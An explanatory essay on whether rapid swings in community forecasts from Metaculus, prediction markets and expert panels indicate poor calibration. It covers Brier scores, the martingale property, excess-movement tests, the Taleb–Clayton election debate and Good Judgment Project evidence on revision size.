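# Do rapid swings in community forecasts signal poor calibration?

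## What is a community forecast, and what makes it well calibrated?

A community forecast combines many people's forecasts of the same event into one number or one probability distribution. Forecasting websites publish community forecasts, betting exchanges produce them through trading, and researchers compute them from surveys of experts. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, one of the most cited is the Metaculus forecast of when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) will arrive.

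Community forecasts sometimes change a lot within a few days or months. Whether such a swing means that the old forecast was wrong, or that the new one is, depends on how the forecast is produced and what makes a probability right.

### How the numbers come about

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly, and nobody stakes money. Its headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a recency-weighted median. Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's latest forecast, ranks these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. As a rule of thumb, about √N of a question's N forecasters have to forecast or update before the figure shifts substantially. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten hold about 43% of the weight and the newest 13 just over half, so 13 people who agree can determine the median regardless of the other 87, whereas an unweighted median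 would require 51.

Withdrawals also move the community forecast. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, which is two years on a twenty-year question. In Metaculus's own example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction starts at 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws. The Community Prediction has fallen twenty points in four days without anyone changing their mind.

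Prediction markets produce forecasts through trading. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and people read its price as a probability. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a buyer of Yes at 70 cents is matched with a buyer of No at 30 cents, and Kalshi's *How are prices determined* treats the 70 cents as a 70% chance. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan call traders who post these offers makers and those who accept them takers.

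Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask). In its own example, a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents show as 37%. If that seller cancels and the next lowest ask is 44 cents, the display rises to 39% without a trade. When the gap exceeds ten cents, as it would if the next ask were 46 cents, Polymarket instead displays the last traded price, however old it is.

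Manifold, which uses play money, fills each trade first against other users' standing offers and then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Manifold explains that heavy past trading does not make the price harder to move, because earlier purchases of Yes and No have already been matched with each other and no longer affect new trades.

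Even on a busy market, the price may not equal the traders' average belief. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the theory. Under one standard assumption about risk aversion, the price is the average belief weighted by each trader's wealth. If traders are risk-neutral, the price gives only loose bounds on the average. The wait for settlement also distorts prices for distant events. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to gain ten cents, which is a good return if the contract settles tomorrow. If it settles in five years, a government bond does better, so the trader stays out and the price goes uncorrected. The traders who remain pull the price towards 50%, because a bet on a 20-cent event ties up 20 cents and a bet against it ties up 80.

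The size of this distortion is unsettled. Page and Clemen estimated the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, using data from 1,787 real markets. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders and two years to settlement, and found a bias of only 0.72 points. In those simulations, paying interest on open positions eliminated about 83% of the accuracy loss caused by the long wait. Kalshi began paying such interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Simulated traders may be more sensible than real ones, so Maresca's estimate is less trustworthy than Page and Clemen's, but theirs comes from markets that paid no interest.

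Panel surveys are the simplest kind of community forecast. Researchers ask a group of experts the same question and combine the answers, either weighting them equally or, as Hanea describes, weighting them by how well each expert scored on similar questions beforehand. The forecast changes only when someone repeats the survey, so a year of gradual drift can show up as a single jump. A change in who replies can also cause a jump.

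### Whether, and when

Some questions ask whether an event will happen by a fixed date. For example, Metaculus asked "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?", which resolved No. Other questions ask when an event will happen. Metaculus asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency, and the answer was 23 July 2022. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus summarises the combined distribution by its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. The range of dates can be open at the end. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the last date on its scale.

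A forecast of when an event will happen in effect gives, for each date, the probability that it will have happened by then. The median is the date when that probability reaches 50%. You therefore can't convert a ten-percentage-point change in the probability for one date into a shift of some number of years in the median, or the reverse, without knowing the rest of the distribution.

### Calibration

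Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. When the forecasts are of dates, a quarter of the events should happen before their 25th-percentile dates and half before their median dates. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast shows very little, since three in ten such events should fail to happen.

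Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction passes this test, with 70% forecasts coming true roughly 70% of the time. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) ran the same test on 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le converted prices to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted the line that best predicts the outcomes from them. A slope of 1 means that prices match frequencies, apart from any general lean towards Yes or No. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

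Sports prices had a slope close to 1 in the last two days before settlement, while weather prices had a slope of 0.69 in the last hour. Political prices on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before settlement, which is far from calibrated. At that slope, a 70-cent contract's log-odds of 0.85 become 1.55, or a probability of about 83%. Political prices on Polymarket also lean towards 50%. The finer differences between categories are less certain, because many trades concern the same event, and Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in slopes is noise.

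Poor calibration at one date implies a predictable drift afterwards. If contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 83% of the time, their price must rise by an average of 13 cents by the time they settle.

### What calibration leaves out

Of the settled Kalshi contracts in Le's data, 38.1% settled Yes. Someone who had forecast 38.1% for every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But the forecasts would have been useless because they would have lacked discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not.

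The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers the more obvious rule of scoring people by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and forecasts q would then expect a score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which keeps rising until q reaches 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. Scores that reward honest forecasts in this way are called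 proper. Hassoun (2025) cautions that this incentive breaks down if only the overall winner gets a prize, since a long shot may then be the best way to finish first.

Suppose four forecasters answer the same fifteen questions, six of which resolve Yes. Three of them, Bea, Cal and Dee, sort the questions identically into five likely ones, of which four resolve Yes, and ten unlikely ones, of which two resolve Yes. The three differ only in the probabilities they assign.

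| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 40% for all fifteen | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bea | 80% for five, 20% for ten | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Cal | 100% for five, 0% for ten | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dee | 60% for five, 40% for ten | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

In each row the score is the sum

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

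To compute the parts, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate, here 40%. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6, and forecasters can't change it.

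Abe always forecasts the base rate and has no calibration error, but scores worst. Dee's forecasts have the fault Le found in political prices, and Cal's have the fault Le found in short-range weather prices.

Scores can be compared directly only when they come from the same set of questions, because uncertainty depends on the questions. Until November 2024, Metaculus ran a second aggregate that weighted forecasters by their track record. On the questions that resolved in 2021, it scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction scored 0.108.

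Papers also use different scales for the Brier score. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so it runs from 0 to 2, and many papers on geopolitical forecasting tournaments still use it. The version above runs from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, the original formula gives exactly double the score, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 on the original scale and 0.25 on the one above.

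### Three claims about a swing

Someone who says that a swing signals poor calibration may mean that the forecast was wrong before the swing, that it is wrong after it, or that the crowd habitually changes its forecasts too much. Testing each claim requires a different comparison.

Measuring error before a swing means comparing forecasts at an early date with the outcomes of every question open at that date. Looking only at the questions that later swung gives the wrong answer. Suppose a crowd forecasts 20% on each of a hundred questions. After some news, it raises twenty of them to 80% and lowers the other eighty to 5%. Sixteen of the twenty events and four of the eighty then happen. The original 20% looks far too low for the first group, where 80% of the events happened, but across all hundred questions twenty events happened, exactly as forecast. The Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.07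 after the news, entirely because of better discrimination, since calibration error is zero on both dates. A better score after a swing is therefore not evidence that the earlier forecasts were miscalibrated.

When measuring error after a swing, it is legitimate to select only the questions whose forecasts moved, because anyone reading the new number can see that it has just moved. The test compares the new probabilities on those questions with how often the events happen. A calibration chart of all questions can miss this error. Suppose events have even odds, and each has two independent clues that are both right 80% of the time. On Monday the crowd follows one clue, and on Tuesday it forgets that clue and follows the other. Its forecasts are always 80% or 20%, and they are perfectly calibrated on each day. But on about a third of the questions the clues conflict, and the forecast swings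 by sixty points. The true chance given both clues is 50% on those questions, so every new forecast is thirty points off. An aggregate that gives most of its weight to the newest forecasts runs some risk of this kind of error if newcomers ignore what earlier forecasters knew.

Whether a crowd habitually moves its forecasts too much has to be judged over the whole series of changes. Overreaction means moving too far on new information, so that later changes tend to reverse the move, while underreaction means moving too little, so that later changes tend to continue it. A sound forecast does neither, because its expected next value is its current value. The test is therefore whether the changes after a move tend to reverse or continue it, or whether the forecasts move more in total than the fall in their uncertainty warrants. A crowd can fail this test on small daily changes and still be right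 about the rare large swing. Because the test uses only the forecasts and not the outcomes, it can be applied to a question that may stay open for decades.

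## How much should a well-calibrated forecast move?

To judge whether a crowd moves its forecasts too much, we need to know how far a sound forecast of the same question would move. On average, that depends only on where the forecast starts. A forecast that starts at 50% should move more before its question resolves than one that starts at 5%, and the exact amounts follow from one property of rational forecasts.

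### The martingale property

A rational forecast is a martingale, meaning its expected next value is its present value. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance and knows that a poll comes out tomorrow, which she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad for the candidate. A good poll would move her to 60% and a bad one to 20%. The average is 40%, so her forecast is consistent. If a good poll would move her to 80%, the average would be 50%, and she should be at 50% already. If she traded a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins, anyone who knew her habits could buy it from her for 40 cents today and sell it back to her for an average of 50 cents tomorrow.

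Under the rules of probability, a forecaster's current probability for an event equals the average of the probabilities she would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece is. Because those weights are her own, a better-informed person may well be able to predict where her forecast will move next.

The martingale property allows large swings but limits how often they should happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If a forecast of 10% had a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, its expected later value would be at least 12%, so it should already be higher. By the same reasoning, at most a quarter of forecasts that start at 20% should ever climb to 80%. A forecast that starts at 50% can reach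 90% up to five times in nine, and one in ten of those that do should then resolve No. So about one in eighteen questions that start at 50% could climb to 90% and still resolve No without anyone having made a mistake.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to work out how much total movement to expect. They define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, with probabilities written as decimals, so a change from 40% to 60% adds 0.04. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They show that a rational forecaster's expected movement between any two dates equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

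Their simplest example is a forecast of whether two fair coins will both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50%, and the second coin takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75, none of which is left at the end.

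The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Call the present forecast p and the next one q. The movement minus the uncertainty reduction in that step is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Given p, the factor 2p − 1 is fixed, and the expected value of p − q is zero because the forecast is a martingale. The whole expression therefore has an expected value of zero, both at each step and summed over all steps. A question that resolves ends with zero uncertainty, so the expected total movement of its forecast is p(1 − p), evaluated at the starting forecast.

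The right-hand side also shows that excess movement is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. A fall from 80% to 70% adds 0.06, and a rise from 80% to 90% subtracts 0.06. For a sound forecaster, these contributions balance out over time. A forecast that jumps thirty points and then returns to where it began has a movement of 0.18 and no uncertainty reduction. A step that starts at exactly 50% always contributes zero, even if the change is unjustified.

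The result holds whether we check the forecast hourly or monthly, as long as we don't choose the dates with hindsight. If we pick out the peaks and troughs from the finished chart, we will find more movement than the theory allows, even for a perfect forecaster. We also need to square the changes before adding them up, because the sum of their absolute sizes has no limit. Many tiny movements back and forth can add up to any total.

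Two rational forecasters can have the same expected movement but update in very different patterns. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considers someone who gives AI a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and whose forecast moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The expected movement is 0.25 and each step adds 0.0001, so this takes 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. A reply on the same page considers a 50% forecast based on a danger spread evenly over ten years. Its expected movement is also 0.25, but it falls by less than 0.1 points in a typical week and changes sharply only if the catastrophe happens.

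### What one jumpy path shows

Augenblick and Rabin open with an invented forecaster, Abigail, who starts at 35% on whether the Republicans will win the next US presidential election. Two shocking revelations take her to 54% and then 78%, and an economic forecast brings her down to 44%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is then 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. The final step to 0% or 100% brings the total to 0.40 if the Republicans lose and 0.52 if they win. A rational forecaster who starts at 35% has an expected movement of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, so Abigail moves roughly 1.8 times as much as expected if they lose and 2.3 times if they win.

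Exceeding 0.23 isn't strong evidence against Abigail, because 0.23 is an average over many possible paths and single paths vary widely around it. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed twenty times its average at most 5% of the time. That gives a cutoff of 4.55 for a path that starts at 35%, and a bound on the variance lowers it to 2.57. Abigail would have to swing between 44% and 78% at least seventeen more times before we could reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that she is rational.

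These cutoffs are conservative because they have to hold for every possible flow of news. For a path that starts at 50%, the same methods give cutoffs of 5 and 2.69. Augenblick and Rabin believe, based on numerical work, the true worst-case cutoff is about 1.31. In a more ordinary setting, where each of a long series of independent clues points the right way 75% of the time, one path in twenty exceeds 0.65. Abigail's path wouldn't be unusual even by that standard.

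Too little movement on a single question is even weaker evidence of poor calibration. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. He has the same small chance of making one each day, and a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he makes none, a rational forecast rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, so its movement is almost zero.

Conclusions therefore have to come from many questions. Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction, so we expect a ratio of 1 from a rational forecaster, and 1.2 means 20% too much movement. As a rule of thumb, they recommend relying on the usual significance test only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that start near 50%. Noise in the reported numbers raises the ratio slightly. In their simulations, random errors that usually stayed within a band ten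 points wide raised it to 1.02, and errors within a band twenty points wide raised it to 1.08.

### How bad updating changes the ratio

Forecasters can go wrong by misjudging new evidence or by misjudging what they already believed. Augenblick and Rabin model both errors with one formula, where odds are p/(1 − p):

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the clue)^β.

A rational forecaster has α = β = 1. A forecaster overreacts when β is above 1 and underreacts when β is below 1. An α below 1 indicates base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to what one already knew. An α above 1 indicates confirmation bias, which here means exaggerating one's existing view.

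In their example, a forecaster correctly starts at 20% and sees one clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clue multiplies the odds by 4 if it points to Yes and by 1/4 if it points to No. Each biased forecaster has one exponent set to 2 or 1/2. The last three columns follow from the formula.

| Forecaster | After a No clue | After a Yes clue | Expected movement | Expected uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
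|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 6% | 50% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 2% | 80% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.4 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 11% | 33% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 11% | 67% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.5 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 2% | 20% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.2 |

Overreaction and base-rate neglect both produce excess movement, because both leave the average forecast closer to 50% than it started. The overreacting forecaster goes from 20% to an average of 27%, because going to 80% instead of 50% on the surprising clue raises the average far more than going to 2% instead of 6% on the expected clue lowers it. The biases differ in that overreaction leaves the forecaster too sure and base-rate neglect leaves them too unsure. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe base-rate neglect as overreaction to new information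 combined with beliefs that are too moderate on average.

Slight base-rate neglect has a large effect over many clues, because the forecaster forgets a bit more at every step. With twenty clues that are each right 75% of the time, setting α to 0.95 gives a ratio of 1.14 and setting it to 0.85 gives 1.66, while setting β to 1.15 gives only 1.16. So when Augenblick and Rabin measured a ratio of 1.20 among individual forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, they couldn't tell from the ratio alone whether people were overreacting to news or slightly forgetting what they knew.

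### Testing whether changes are correlated

The more familiar test for overreaction and underreaction is whether one change in a forecast predicts the next, since successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated.

The correlation test checks for reversals of the latest change, while the excess-movement test checks for a pull towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin compared the two on simulated sets of 100 questions. With mild overreaction (β = 1.2), the excess-movement test rejected rationality in 62% of the sets and the correlation test in 14%. With slight base-rate neglect (α = 0.95), the figures were 70% and 24%. They expected the excess-movement test, which is their own, to be good at finding these biases, so the comparison somewhat favours it. They accept that the correlation test is probably better when a forecaster overreacts to a headline and corrects herself by the next period.

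The correlation test also depends on the length of the period. If a crowd takes a week to correct an overreaction to a headline, comparing each day's change with the previous day's may not detect it. The simplest version of the test is also unreliable for probabilities because it assumes that all changes have similar variance, but changes are small near 0% and 100% and large near 50%. That version wrongly rejected a perfectly rational forecaster in 67% of simulated sets, so the figures above come from a version that corrects for the problem.

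### Calibrated, but moving too much or too little

None of these tests measures calibration. A forecaster who follows each day's new clue and forgets the last one, like the crowd in the earlier example, is perfectly calibrated every day. But if the clues are independent and each is right 80% of the time, her expected movement over thirty days is about 3.6, or fourteen times the 0.25 expected from a rational forecaster who starts at 50%.

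Her discrimination doesn't improve as the clues accumulate. Her Brier score is 0.16 on both the first day and the thirtieth, when someone who had combined all thirty clues would be almost certain of the answer. Calibration checks can't detect this fault because they compare each forecast with the outcome, not with other forecasts.

Real forecasts can also be well calibrated but move too little. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the previous ten years. When Kevin Kouzmanoff of the San Diego Padres tied a game with a home run in May 2008, the Padres' chance went from 26.8% to 59.6%. Augenblick and Rabin collected these forecasts for 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010 and found a ratio of 0.931, so the forecasts moved about 7% too little. With over 900,000 observations, chance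 is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. Augenblick and Rabin still describe the model as well calibrated.

A model built on real frequencies may break the rule because baseball changed, making leads safer than they had been over the previous decade. The model may also use only the current score and ignore how the game reached it, and a forecast that drops information it used earlier is no longer a martingale. Dropping information doesn't always reduce movement, as the example of the forecaster with the daily clue shows. Having too few similar past games would also distort the forecasts, but by making them move too much.

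Evidence of excess movement is not evidence of miscalibration, or vice versa, because a forecaster can have either fault without the other. For example, someone who starts at 60% on events with even odds and then updates perfectly is miscalibrated at the start but does not move excessively. In the simulations with 100 questions, the excess-movement test rejected rationality for such a forecaster 6% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. The test checks whether changes in a forecast are consistent with each other, and a person can revise consistently from a wrong starting point.

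### Taleb's case against volatile election forecasts

The best-known argument that swings reveal bad forecasting concerns the 2016 US presidential election. In the last five months of the race, the website FiveThirtyEight put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning between 55% and 85%. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) argued that swings in forecasts like these were serious errors. Taleb treats a forecast as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the candidate wins. If a forecaster's numbers swing predictably, a trader could buy from the forecaster and later sell back at a profit. Under a rule he takes from option pricing, a forecast should stay closer to 50% and vary less when the final vote is more uncertain. In his view, forecasters who called the race very uncertain but moved from 48% to 15% violated the no-arbitrage condition, which requires that prices offer nobody a riskless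 profit.

Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, replied that the option-pricing rule is half wrong. For a given lead in the polls, expecting more volatility does bring the forecast closer to 50%, but if opinion really is more volatile, the lead also moves further. When forecasters expect as much volatility as there turns out to be, the two effects cancel. Clayton's example is a race in which the vote share follows a random walk and the candidates start tied. Halfway to election day, a correct forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, however large or small the daily changes in the polls, so three in ten such forecasts would be below 15% or above 85%. Augenblick and Rabin's result is consistent with this, since the expected movement from an even start is 0.25 whatever the volatility of the polls.

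Clayton also argued that forecasts are automatically martingales if they come from consistent use of conditional probability. A trader who knows more than the forecaster can expect to make money, but that is a risky bet, not arbitrage. Arbitrage would require the forecaster to give zero probability to something that could happen.

Taleb and Dhruv Madeka wrote in a rejoinder, reprinted in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), that Taleb had never claimed that forecasts should sit at 50%, only that they are pulled towards it. They added that polls need not be martingales, but any probability that people can trade on must be.

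Clayton is right about the volatility rule, but his second argument assumes that the forecaster updates consistently, and Taleb's complaint was that real forecasters don't. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s election model, discussed this problem in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020). He noted that polls tend to drift back towards their earlier level, and that a forecast should allow for this in advance. Suppose a candidate gains five points after her party's convention, and candidates usually lose four of those points within a month. A forecast that doesn't allow for the loss will jump and then predictably fall back. Gelman thought that FiveThirtyEight's method was clearly not Bayesian updating, so there was no reason to expect its forecasts to be a martingale. He added that even a fully Bayesian model won't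 respond to a major news event until the polls change.

Commenters on Gelman's post disagreed about whether anyone can test a single series of forecasts. Some said that being a martingale is a property of the forecaster's probabilities, not of the published numbers. Others replied that if a forecast jumps between 1% and 99% every few days, the model behind it must be wrong, whatever it implies about its own forecasts. The single-path cutoffs support the second view for extreme cases. A forecast that starts at 50%, falls to 1% and then makes three jumps between 1% and 99% has a movement of 3.1, above the cutoff of 2.69. The 2016 case can't settle the argument, because a few swings between 55% and 85% produce far less movement than the cutoff.

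Taleb's argument also relies on traders to remove predictable swings in market prices. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020), doubt that traders do this in political betting. Prediction markets often have little trading, and their prices can overreact to polls or be driven by their own past movements. In the much busier sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices moved about as much as the reduction in uncertainty warranted.

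### Predictable drift

Many people infer from the martingale property that a rational forecast can't have a predictable trend. They conclude that when a forecast slides from 40% to 37% to 34% over successive weeks, the crowd is updating too slowly. Community forecasts often slide this way.

The most likely change in a forecast can differ from the average change. Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within ten weeks, and the event has a 5% chance of happening in any week if it hasn't happened yet. The correct forecast at the start is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. After one week, there is a 95% chance that the event hasn't happened and the correct forecast falls to 37.0%, and a 5% chance that it has happened and the forecast jumps to 100%. The average of these forecasts is 0.95 × 37.0% + 0.05 × 100%, or 40.1%, so the average change is zero.

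The forecast is a martingale, and yet anyone can say in advance that it will probably fall next week. If the event never happens, the correct forecast goes through the following values at the end of every second week:

| Weeks left | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

About 60% of such questions end this way, with ten falls in a row. If a crowd anticipated the trend and went straight to 10%, its forecast would be far too low, because the event happens 40% of the time.

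Deadlines aren't the only cause of this skew. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate more often than not, because she thinks the candidate is more likely to win than lose. The news might raise her forecast to 63% two times in three and lower it to 54% one time in three, which still averages 60%. Her forecast will rise more often than it falls, but the falls will be larger. The reverse is true of forecasts below 50%.

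Skew also makes total movement vary widely between questions. On the ten-week questions where nothing happens, it is only about 0.016. On the rest it averages about 0.57, almost all of it from a single jump. The overall average is 0.24, as expected from a starting forecast of 40.1%. A perfect forecaster would therefore seem to underreact if we looked only at the quiet questions, and to overreact if we looked only at those with a jump.

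A crowd that takes in news slowly can also drift in one direction for weeks. To tell this from correct drift, we again need every question that began at a similar level, including the ones that jumped. If 40% of the events first forecast at 40% happened, the slow decline on the ones that didn't was correct. If only 25% happened, the crowd started too high, and the drift was a correction it could have made on the first day.

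## Are forecasters who make large revisions less accurate?

On average, forecasters who make large revisions are less accurate. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of the project's volunteers, who forecast 481 geopolitical questions. Half of the questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The volunteers worked alone, could not see each other's forecasts, and could revise whenever they liked.

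### Measuring revisions

Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, later 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. Atanasov and colleagues ignore the repeated entry, so they count three forecasts and an average revision of 28 points, the mean of 20 and 36. By these measures, the average participant made two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved 20 points per revision.

The team split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured how the person revised on one half, and used that to predict their accuracy on the other. They repeated this with fifty different splits. Measuring revisions and accuracy on the same questions would be misleading, because a surprising event forces people to make large revisions and also worsens their scores. The two would then be correlated even if the size of revisions were unrelated to skill.

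Forecasters who made larger revisions were less accurate. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. An otherwise similar forecaster would score 0.33 if their revisions averaged 10 points and 0.39 if they averaged 31 points. Revising often helped by about as much as revising in small steps. The size of a person's revisions was also a stable habit, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two halves of the data, slightly higher than the 0.75 for accuracy.

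To see where the advantage came from, Atanasov and colleagues split the sample at the median revision size (19 points) and the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question).

| Revisions | Forecasters | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.583 | 0.432 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.014 | 0.224 | 0.583 | 0.374 |
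| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.583 | 0.394 |
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.583 | 0.292 |

People who made large revisions were worse calibrated, whether they revised often or rarely. On a yes-or-no question, a calibration error of 0.023 on this scale corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and 0.002 to a gap of about 3 points. But calibration accounts for 0.021 of the 0.140 difference in Brier score between the best and worst groups, and the other 85% comes from the best group's better discrimination.

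Smaller revisions also went with better scores among superforecasters, the project's name for the top 2% of forecasters each season, and the link was as strong as in the main sample. These forecasters went on to work in teams, where they made about five forecasts per question and revised them by only 11 points at a time.

### Better starting points

To test whether people should revise less, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated every series of forecasts with each revision up to 30% smaller or 30% larger. The forecaster above would go from 25% to 39% to 14% with revisions 30% smaller, and from 25% to 51% to 4% with revisions 30% larger. They then scored the last forecast in each series.

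Shrinking everyone's revisions made the scores worse, by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20–30% improved the scores by about 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. By this test, people revised slightly too little, but this barely affected their scores.

Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate because they had started closer to the truth. The link between revision size and accuracy was nearly three times as strong for first forecasts as for last ones, and it disappeared in the final third of the time a question was open. Suppose the evidence eventually justifies a forecast of 10%. Someone who started at 15% needs to move 5 points, while someone who started at 50% needs to move 40. If both revisions were 30% smaller, the first person would end up at 11.5% and the second at 22%.

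Revision frequency was related to accuracy differently than revision size was. Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so they probably improved by keeping up with events.

The results depend partly on the questions. In 73% of them, forecasters predicted whether something would change by a deadline, and nothing did. The correct forecast on such a question usually declines in small steps, as in the ten-week example, so a good forecaster will make small revisions. On the remaining questions, the link between revision size and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that their findings extend to sports or drug trials, where a single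 event can justify a very large revision. They are more confident about political upheavals, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis, but the weaker link on questions where something changed is a reason to be less confident than they are.

### Does training work by making revisions smaller?

At the start of each season, the project randomly assigned about half of its participants to an hour of training on how to find base rates, combine conflicting sources and update on new information. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the four seasons.

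Trained forecasters made revisions about 12% smaller than untrained forecasters did, averaging 19 points instead of 22. A statistical analysis estimated that these smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. Trained forecasters also forecast 15% more often, which accounted for an estimated 17% of the effect, but the confidence interval for that estimate included zero.

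The 29% figure is less secure than the effect of training itself, because the project randomly assigned training but not how much each person revised. The figure depends on the assumption that smaller revisions improved accuracy. But the training told people to start from base rates, not to make smaller revisions. Starting from base rates could have improved their first forecasts, which would then have needed smaller revisions. This explanation fits better with the simulation, in which making revisions smaller made forecasts worse.

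### Too much movement in the same tournament

The simulation suggests that the forecasters underreacted slightly. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test, which compares belief movement with uncertainty reduction, to forecasts from the same tournament and found overreaction instead. Their data covered 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events between 2011 and 2014. Beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted, and 64% of the forecasters showed too much movement.

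People who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of the year also tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation was 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average, for whom the measure is less noisy. Careless data entry is unlikely to explain the excess movement. Random errors around a 50% forecast would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to produce this much, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high.

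Atanasov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own sample. Average excess movement per question was 0.074 for people who made large revisions and 0.006 for people who made small ones. The second figure is not clearly different from zero. The sample as a whole moved too much, but it would have scored slightly better with larger revisions.

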